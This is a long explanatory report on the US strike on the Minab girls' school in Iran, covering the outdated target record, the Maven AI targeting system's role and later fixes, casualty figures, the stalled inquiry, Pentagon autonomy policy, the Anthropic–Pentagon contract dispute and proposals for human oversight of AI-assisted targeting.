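The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes satellite images from 2013 that showed the base and the school building in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and images from 2017 show an outdoor play area. In 2022 more walls went up around a medical clinic in the same complex. An image from December 2025, two months before the strike, showed what looked like a crowd of people playing in the schoolyard.

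Someone looking at recent images could therefore have recognised the school. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a commentary from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, mentions painted walls and sports fields, and finds no sign that the military was using any part of the building.

The school had a link to the IRGC. According to a reconstruction by the news agency AP, it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name set up for families close to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority. The link did not make the school a lawful target, but it could have misled a checker that looked for IRGC connections.

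### A correct note in the wrong tool

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the authoritative database that staffs use to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times reported this from the Pentagon inquiry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official similarly told AP that the analyst's discovery wasn't shared widely enough between agencies, and that the people developing targets never knew the building was a school.

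The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the system in 2020.

Analysts reviewed the site several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. The published accounts don't explain why. The reviewers may still have taken the buildings for a base, in which case better images or a new reviewer might have helped. Or they may have recognised the school but assumed that correcting the record was somebody else's job, a problem that new images would not fix.

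Reports also differ on how old the intelligence was. The New York Times put the imagery at seven years old, according to The Decoder, while CNN's sources said some targets, including the school, were based on information about ten years old. If the Times is right, the images were taken after the fence, separate entrance and play area were added and would have shown them. A careful second look might then have been enough to identify the school.

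### The weeks before the war

CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders pushed hard for targets to be produced quickly as the war approached. Short of time, officers and analysts first updated the entries for "high-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and threatened US forces most directly. They did not update many lower-tier entries, including the one for Minab.

That order of work was reasonable, since a launcher's location goes out of date in hours. But a strike on a building can wait a day, so it is much harder to explain why the staff didn't hold back the fixed targets whose information it had not updated.

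The staff also had warnings. Both MIDB and MARS marked their information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use, 袁 reports, citing CNN. The alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also relies on CNN. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, for what the sources called "expediency". In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

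Commanders can easily override a warning that all the information on Iran needs refreshing, because it applies equally to hundreds of genuine bases. It is harder to override a warning that a particular building has a playground. The published accounts suggest that commanders received the general kind of warning, though an individual target's page may have held more specific information.

Two further reviews might have stopped the strike. One is vetting by the intelligence agencies, which is optional under current US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

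The other usually takes place in the last 24 to 48 hours. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes how reviewers look over planned targets once more and, if something seems odd, ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images in detail. This order is unhelpful because the software is good at noticing small changes but runs only after a person becomes suspicious, and a person with an outdated file has little reason to be suspicious.

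The no-strike list was another chance to catch the error, but it was also out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that this was well known while he was there. Congress had ordered the centre's creation in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut its staff heavily, which Bryant says stopped its work on updating the list. The list was already outdated before the cuts, but they removed people whose job was to fix it.

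### The morning of 28 February

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, so the first day's count was about three times the daily average.

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40, teachers heard that Tehran was being bombed and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, which the second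 missile struck. Airwars (2026) collected both accounts. Iran's education ministry said the school was attacked three times, and AP's analysis of satellite images found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

By then parents had been coming and going at the school, and a drone overhead might have shown them in time for someone to call off the strike. It isn't publicly known whether anyone was watching the site, whether the missiles could still have been diverted, who approved the strike, or how long that person spent on the decision.

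### How many people died

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. AP gives Airwars' upper estimate as 168. A UN-mandated fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

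Some sources still give higher figures. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, but the prosecutor said a detailed investigation had reduced the count to 156. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a toll of at least 175 that Iranian authorities gave The New York Times, and the senators repeated that figure in July. CNN's Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. The figure of 182 may come from mistaking the earlier total of 168 for the number of children.

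The figures around 157 are the most reliable because they are backed by victims' names. Airwars counted a name from the prosecutor's list only if it could find an independent source. Rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman, so early totals were bound to be rough.

### Three accounts of AI's part

Bloomberg, which interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gives the most detailed account of AI's role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) and EconoTimes summarise Bloomberg's account. Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, gave his opinion at a conference in Delhi in October.

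| Account | AI's part | People's part | How the source would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes and Chennamkulath | Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day | The record was outdated and wrongly classified the site, time was short, and some staff trusted Maven too much | Involvement in the unpublished review |
| Albergotti | Not the cause of the error | Analysts missed the changes, or failed to enter them in the database | Military experience, or knowledge of parts of the campaign |
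| Petraeus | Helped with targeting | A person made the final decision | His own assessment |

These three accounts could all be true if people failed to correct a record, Maven made a recommendation based on it, and a person accepted that recommendation. Petraeus does not contradict Bloomberg, which did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. His point rules out an autonomous weapon, but a person could still have hurriedly approved the strike based on an old file.

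Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. That is a fair point about what AI could do if asked to look. But in February, Maven was apparently used to turn existing records into a list of targets, and good image analysis elsewhere doesn't help if nobody uses it. Albergotti also wrote six months before Bloomberg published its account from inside the review.

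All the sources have a stake in where the blame falls. A former official who believes in military AI may prefer to blame the analysts, and an officer at Central Command may prefer to blame either the software or the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the databases. In March, when the inquiry was only beginning, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" rather than new technology, as Klare reports.

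#### Speed as a cause

AI may also have contributed by letting the military strike so many places at once. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources. If that work had still taken hours, Central Command would probably have chosen fewer targets for the first day and started with the most important. It might have left a low-tier site like the one in Minab until later, giving someone more time to update the site's entry.

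Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster and on a larger scale, and left fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their designers intended and that people may have been unable to keep up.

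A weakness of the argument is that commanders chose the pace, and a staff could use the time Maven saves to check each target twice. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the demand for targets would have put pressure on any staff, though it would have been harder to meet without Maven.

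#### What "too much confidence" could mean

Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. That could mean they ignored evidence against the target because Maven had recommended it, which would be automation bias. It could also mean they took a recommendation to mean that somebody had already verified the target, when Maven had only drawn on the same record as everyone else.

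If the warnings about old intelligence reached the approving officer's screen, an officer who weighed everything there correctly would have held back the strike, and better training would address a failure to do so. Training would not address the problem if more senior commanders overrode the warnings for the whole list and the approving officer never saw them, because even an officer with perfect judgment might then have seen an ordinary naval base.

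### What only the full inquiry could settle

President Trump has cast doubt on US responsibility. He told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us", and later suggested that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated, without offering evidence. He has also conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces may have been to blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

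The rest of the evidence points firmly to the United States. According to Cohen, the military's first damage assessments indicated within a week that a US strike had hit the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Nobody seriously disputes that the building was a working school or that most of the dead were children. Every detailed account of the targeting mentions an outdated record.

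It is less certain how the site got onto the first day's target list. In a letter, Senator Kaine describes lists of targets selected before the war and supposedly verified (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). Maven may have added the school to such a list, moved it up the list, or only matched it with a weapon. The software's logs could show which of these it did, if Central Command kept them along with the version of Maven in use that day.

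The inquiry could also establish what each warning contained, who dismissed it, whether anyone asked for vetting, and what the later reviewers saw when they looked at the site. For some of these questions, records of which images the staff opened would be more reliable than interviews.

Even then, investigators may be unable to establish whether the strike would have happened without Maven. They can reconstruct what Maven did, but they would also have to know how the same staff would have worked under the same pressure with older tools. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows that a staff can make this kind of mistake without AI.

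### Legal findings and the hearing in Congress

The UN-mandated mission concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school in a US airstrike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...", according to EconoTimes.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and an officer who sincerely believed that the building belonged to a naval base would have a strong defence. The bypassed warnings are therefore the most important evidence in any criminal case. A commander who knew that the intelligence might be ten years old, and approved the strikes without a check there was time to make, could have been reckless. It is debatable whether a general warning about a whole list is enough to show recklessness about one building.

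It is easier to argue that the United States failed to take feasible precautions, the duty under customary law on which Human Rights Watch bases its analysis. The images existed, an analyst had already worked out what the building was, and the target couldn't move. The United States also chose the date of the attack, which weakens its best defence, that staff had thousands of entries to update before a surprise attack.

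Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the targeting for the website Just Security, treats the strike primarily as an intelligence failure. Orenstein argues that the law of armed conflict requires the military to learn from it and reform to prevent another. If so, an inquiry that cleared everyone of a crime would still have to explain how a correct note could go unread for seven years.

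At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their view, because people were involved at every stage of the process that led to it.

### Who has answered for the strike

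As far as is publicly known, the military had disciplined nobody over the strike by late October, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility. By contrast, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month, according to AP.

The Minab inquiry has moved slowly. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April. Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the 25 senators demanded, within a week, the full report and a plan to prevent a repeat. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November, and on 23 October EconoTimes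 found no release date.

Cohen reports that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment for Minab. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally carry out this review of all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike. One source said Pentagon leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review. Sources also said Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while the strikes continued, so colleagues still choosing targets couldn't learn from them.

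The official also said the findings were released late because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That is plausible, and it shows how responsibility can spread until nobody seems to hold much of it. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note did the job correctly, but later reviewers didn't change the record, an agency ran a database that didn't receive the note, and target developers relied on that database.

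If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders bypassed warnings that the information was unreliable, although they had the authority to wait. They would have known more and had more control than the officer who gave the last approval, so there would be people to blame despite the use of machines. An inquiry that examined only the approving officer or Maven would miss the commanders' role.

### The changes to Maven

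Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises that report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The staff also uses more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

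Maven was an AI adviser in February and is now also an AI checker. Officials stress that it does not select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases.

#### Errors the checker would probably catch

A system that compares an old record with a recent image should catch a case like Minab fairly easily, because the fence, the entrance and the play area were all visible from above. If the system ran the comparison on every planned target, a person would no longer have to become suspicious first, as the earlier procedure required.

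It could also catch contradictions between records, such as "naval facility" and "school". But to find the 2019 note, Maven would need access to the tool that held it. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. Bloomberg's account of the changes, as relayed by The Yeshiva World, doesn't mention whether Maven can now read those databases.

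A warning about the age of the intelligence would add little, because the staff already had such warnings. The new flags will help if they are specific enough to be hard for an officer to dismiss. "Children's play area visible in December" would be harder to dismiss than "Record last updated in 2016", because it applies to very few military bases, while the 2016 flag applies to a large part of the list.

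#### Errors it would share

The checker starts from the same databases as the adviser, so it will share any error in them that recent evidence doesn't contradict. This could happen if a clinic moved into an office building without changing the exterior, or if clouds or a shortage of satellites left the staff without new images of the region. If one platform does both jobs, the checker and the adviser are also more likely to share software and assumptions about what a military site looks like.

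Recognising a building's purpose is harder than noticing that the building has changed. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. These figures can't be used to predict how the new checks will perform, because the software has changed since then and the data don't concern schools, but they are a good reason to ask for current figures.

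A new wall, for example, could mean that a base has closed off a sensitive area or that a school has separated itself from the base. A checker trained mostly on military sites might give the first explanation, and an analyst who already assumes the same would find its answer convincing.

The checks can also introduce new mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in the spring and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. AI had helped produce the report, and the military had already begun planning a response. A checker that misread a source in a similar way could give false reassurance about a school, or wrongly report a hospital on a missile base.

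#### What outside sources add

Public information is useful here mainly because it comes from outside the target database. Business listings, online maps and local news could each have shown that children attended the school, whatever MIDB recorded. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the database with services such as Google Maps and having people review any mismatch.

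The work looks manageable. If such a comparison flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed 15 minutes for each flagged target, the review would take 12.5 hours. One analyst could easily do that over weeks of planning, but not in the last hour before a strike. The check therefore belongs in the preparation of the list, when somebody can still remove a target without disrupting the whole plan.

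Outside sources can also be wrong. A map may omit a village school or still show one that closed years ago, and an enemy who knows that targets are checked against maps could label a barracks as a kindergarten. Approving a strike because no map shows a school would be dangerous. If a source does list one, reviewers should at least check recent images, which are much harder to fake than a label.

#### After a flag

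Like the 2019 note, a flag in Maven could be correct but leave the error in the authoritative database, MIDB, because it is stored elsewhere. The new Maven might spot a school, and an officer might remove it from the next day's target list, while MIDB still records a naval base. The next staff to build a list from MIDB, perhaps with different software, would then start with the same mistake.

Letting Maven change the database on its own would be risky, because an AI error would then spread to everyone who uses the database. It would be better if a specific flag automatically suspended the target until a named analyst had resolved the flag and entered the result in the database. A commander could still override the suspension for a target that couldn't wait, but would have to give a reason for that particular building. In February, according to CNN, commanders were able to set aside warnings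 that covered a large part of the list at once.

Central Command could test the new Maven by giving it the records as they stood on 27 February and seeing whether it flags the school. Passing would prove little by itself, because the developers knew what had gone wrong in Minab when they made the changes. A more demanding test would use other misidentified buildings that the developers had never seen, mixed with genuine bases of the same age. Maven would be tested on them twice, once with only the military's databases and once with recent images and public sources added. Comparing the results would show how much of the improvement comes from the software and how much from the added sources.

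## Government policies and supplier contracts

The checks that Central Command added to Maven after Minab apply only to that system, and rules for a whole military have to come from written policy. The main American policy on machines that use force is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service traces it to November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version. The directive covers the Pentagon's own weapons from design to use. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, although the agency has been active in using armed drones.

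### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets once activated, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only what an operator has selected. The operator can select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific target group, so a weapon sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

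This line can be hard to draw when an AI supervisor directs the weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a person selected or choosing its own targets.

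The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive doesn't define the phrase. US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't spend 15 minutes on each missile. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone has failed to meet the requirement.

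The requirement is mainly about the weapon's design. A weapon can meet it by giving an officer good evidence and a cancel button, even if the officer approves everything after 20 seconds. Other passages require the armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement, and require anyone who authorises or operates a weapon to do so with "appropriate care". Neither passage sets a minimum amount of time or evidence.

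Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will break off an attack or consult an operator if it can't stay within the time and area the commander intended. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the expected environment requires a new review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the process for an urgent military need.

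Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, such as missile attacks. That exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis when they are used for missile defence, as Patriot was when it shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how the senior review applies to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works.

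### Whether it reaches AI advisers and checkers

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to exempt a headquarters tool like Maven. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting an operator to potential targets and prioritizing selected targets. The directive applies when an armed drone's own software marks a building for its pilot, but probably not when Maven marks the same building on a staff officer's screen a week earlier. By the time of the strike, however, a whole staff may have based its plans on Maven's nomination.

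The directive would likewise cover an AI checker that runs on board an armed drone and looks for a red crescent on the roof, but probably not one that runs in an office and compares the target file with recent photographs. It is much harder to argue that an AI supervisor that assigns targets to armed drones is not part of a weapon system.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI advisers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Either change could bring AI advisers under the directive's testing rules. But the advisers might still be exempt from senior review, because a process in which a person approves each target seems to count as semi-autonomous. A revision meant to subject them to senior review would have to require it explicitly.

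The directive also has a narrow purpose, which is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks something that commanders and operators did not mean to target. At Minab the missiles hit a building on the target list. The strike was arguably still unintended, since nobody has suggested that the staff meant to attack a school, but no test of the missiles would have revealed the mistake, which was in the target record.

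### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days later, to update its 2023 directive and told it to review the text every year after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires all AI adopted by the national security agencies to be reliable and controllable, where controllable means that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. This requirement is broader than the directive because it covers AI advisers and checkers. However, the memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Its paragraph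 on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't mention mistaken attacks.

US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire, including cases that start with a targeting recommendation, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that the concern about friendly fire is sensible.

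In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, based on Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a mission statement about building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to a government audit reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

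Congress has considered writing its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that people exercise appropriate judgement, whereas the directive requires that weapons allow them to do so. People would have to be able to intervene in or stop the systems, which would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons.

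### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Limits can come from supplier contracts as well as government policy. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, had safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed the two safeguards.

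On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Arms Control Association called the measures unprecedented.

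The war with Iran began the next day. Human Rights Watch notes that US forces reportedly relied on Maven, with Claude built into it, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. If those reports are right, the military was still using Claude in combat just after the president had ordered agencies to stop. The disputed safeguard that Anthropic defended would not have prevented this use, because it applied to fully autonomous weapons and Claude was reportedly part of a system that advised people on targets.

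In June the presidential memorandum made the government's position a general rule. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or make major changes to it without approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Any supplier that wants limits like Anthropic's now has to negotiate them with agencies bound by the memorandum.

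#### Who should set the limits

The memorandum's case for government control rests on the chain of command, which runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A company also can't see most of the classified information behind a military decision. And a force that has planned an operation around software needs it to keep working. If a supplier switched off an AI checker mid-campaign, civilians could be among those who suffered.

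A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for those uses. A contract that permits any lawful use fits poorly with that requirement. "Lawful" is also a weak standard when some of the most important limits are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite in 90 days. A company's staff may also not want to help build certain weapons. But a refusal may only change who does the work, as happened when Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven.

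Declining to sell a product for some purpose is different from selling it and later switching it off. The government has a strong case against a supplier that could disable a system during a battle, but a weaker one against a supplier that states its limits before the contract is signed, because the military can then buy from somebody else. The memorandum doesn't clearly separate the two, since its objection covers any company able to "prevent use" of a system.

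Someone also has to interpret contract limits, for example by deciding whether the swarm chasing the scattered tanks breaks a ban on use in fully autonomous weapons. A company lawyer is poorly placed to decide that during a fight. The two sides could reduce the problem by basing limits on test results. For example, the supplier could state that its model hasn't passed a test for recognising clinics from drone video. A named official could still decide to use the model for that task, but would have to record the reason. This wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to the use on moral grounds.

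### What a ban on fully autonomous weapons leaves out

A ban would cover a weapon like Russia's V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. It would not have covered the reported use of Lavender in Gaza or of Maven in Iran, where people approved the targets. Under a ban, an officer could still approve a strike after 20 seconds, an AI adviser could leave out the option of waiting a day, and an AI checker could rely on the same outdated file as the adviser.

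A government could also comply with a ban without changing its equipment much. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently find, track and attack targets by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. This would comply with a ban whether the operator decided carefully or just pressed a button quickly.

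A ban still matters to anyone who believes a person should consider each decision to kill, and it would prevent some attacks that nobody had time to stop. But it deals with the last step in targeting. In Minab the serious mistakes came earlier, when people failed to correct a record and then overrode warnings about it.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain is also trying to speed up targeting. British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch notes that the project's backers presented it as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and so double the army's lethality. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), an article for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's plans over human control and the risk to civilians, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record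 civilian harm. That failure would make the new software hard to judge, because measuring how often it picks the wrong building requires finding out what the strikes hit.

UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. In 2023 the UN set 2026 as the target for concluding a binding agreement that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The experts were still discussing draft text in 2025. Just Security's analysis from the summer of 2026 describes modest progress but no agreement, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

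The General Assembly has opened a separate discussion that is more relevant to AI advisers. Under its resolution 80/58, governments and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI in general. States have also signed several voluntary declarations on the subject. Human Rights Watch complains that these rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which could obscure duties states already have under international law. Broad language makes it easier for many governments to sign, but an officer can't use it to decide whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target.

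### Proposals for reform

Most proposals about AI advisers would keep the systems in use and change what the people working with them have to do. The proposals differ a lot in cost and in how much they would have helped in cases like Minab.

#### A named person and a kept record

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that one person in the chain of command be accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, so that responsibility isn't spread so widely that nobody holds any. The rule would be very easy to adopt, but an army could comply by naming the officer who gives final approval and changing nothing else. This could create a moral crumple zone, in which the officer takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The rule would work better if the named person saw every warning about the target and had the power to delay the strike.

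Commanders can object that officers who fear personal blame will hesitate when soldiers need help, which is a real risk. They can also object that the chain of command already makes them responsible, but eight months after the Minab strike, no one had been held accountable through it.

Better records would help when a military can't tell whether AI had any part in an attack, as with the student killed in Iraq in 2024. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want forces to keep logs, along with the model's reasoning in a form people can read. But a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is easier to rely on a record of the model version, the files it used, the warnings it gave and how long the officer took.

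Storing the logs costs money, and a detailed account of how a force chooses targets would be very useful to an enemy. Officers may also worry about how a court could use it. Keeping the logs secret addresses the risk from an enemy, but then the military may be the only one to read them. The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Records of near misses are especially valuable because inquiries rarely cover them. The House Armed Services Committee has also drafted a programme for reporting AI incidents.

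#### Reviewing every nomination and limiting the pace

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. This addresses automation bias and approval without looking, and mainly requires staff time. The United States reported 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, or about 342 a day. If AI had nominated all of them and each needed an hour of review in total, the reviews would take about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That is roughly twice the 20-person team that Maven's supporters boast about, but only about 2% of the 2,000 people in the targeting cell of 2003.

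An hour's review may be too long for some military targets. A rocket launcher may move in five minutes, so a workable rule would let commanders shorten the review for mobile threats but not for buildings. The review also has to bring in new evidence. Analysts looked at the Minab site several times after 2019, but the database still listed it as a naval facility.

Human Rights Watch wants limits on speed and scale so that users can mentally handle the work. In an eight-hour shift, an officer can approve 1,440 targets at 20 seconds each, or 32 at 15 minutes each. A limit on approvals per officer would be easy to audit and would prevent headquarters from demanding careful review at a pace that makes it impossible. Human Rights Watch also argues that a force that chooses to work so fast can't legally use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

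Armed forces are likely to resist this limit more than they resist record-keeping, because speed is a major reason they buy these systems. A slower pace could give the enemy time to recover or move its weapons, and might prolong a war. Air-defence crews couldn't follow the limit and would need an exemption. A force could keep its pace by hiring more reviewers, but would lose some of the savings that made the software attractive.

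#### Testing before use

A commander who relies on an untested AI adviser does not know how large a risk that is. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that they are now testing it on the battlefield. Simulations only partly show how a system will perform, and data from one war may be misleading in another. Testing therefore takes time and skilled people, and has to continue as the software and the war change.

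The US government accepts much of this in principle. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the 2026 defence act requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The June memorandum also orders new testing methods and plans for a test range. It is harder to decide whether a system should enter service before its tests are finished. According to the memorandum, "undue bureaucracy" slowed adoption while rivals moved ahead, and officers may reasonably worry about leaving troops with worse tools. But a testing rule that could be waived whenever a war is near would not apply when the military most needs it.

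Funding is another problem, because the Senate draft would give much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even a small test could be useful if it ran the adviser and the checker together on the same past cases.

#### A moratorium

Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states could ensure, among other things, reliable data, informed human decisions, and predictable, explainable systems. The argument for a moratorium is that the other reforms could take years, while people are already choosing targets with advice from AI.

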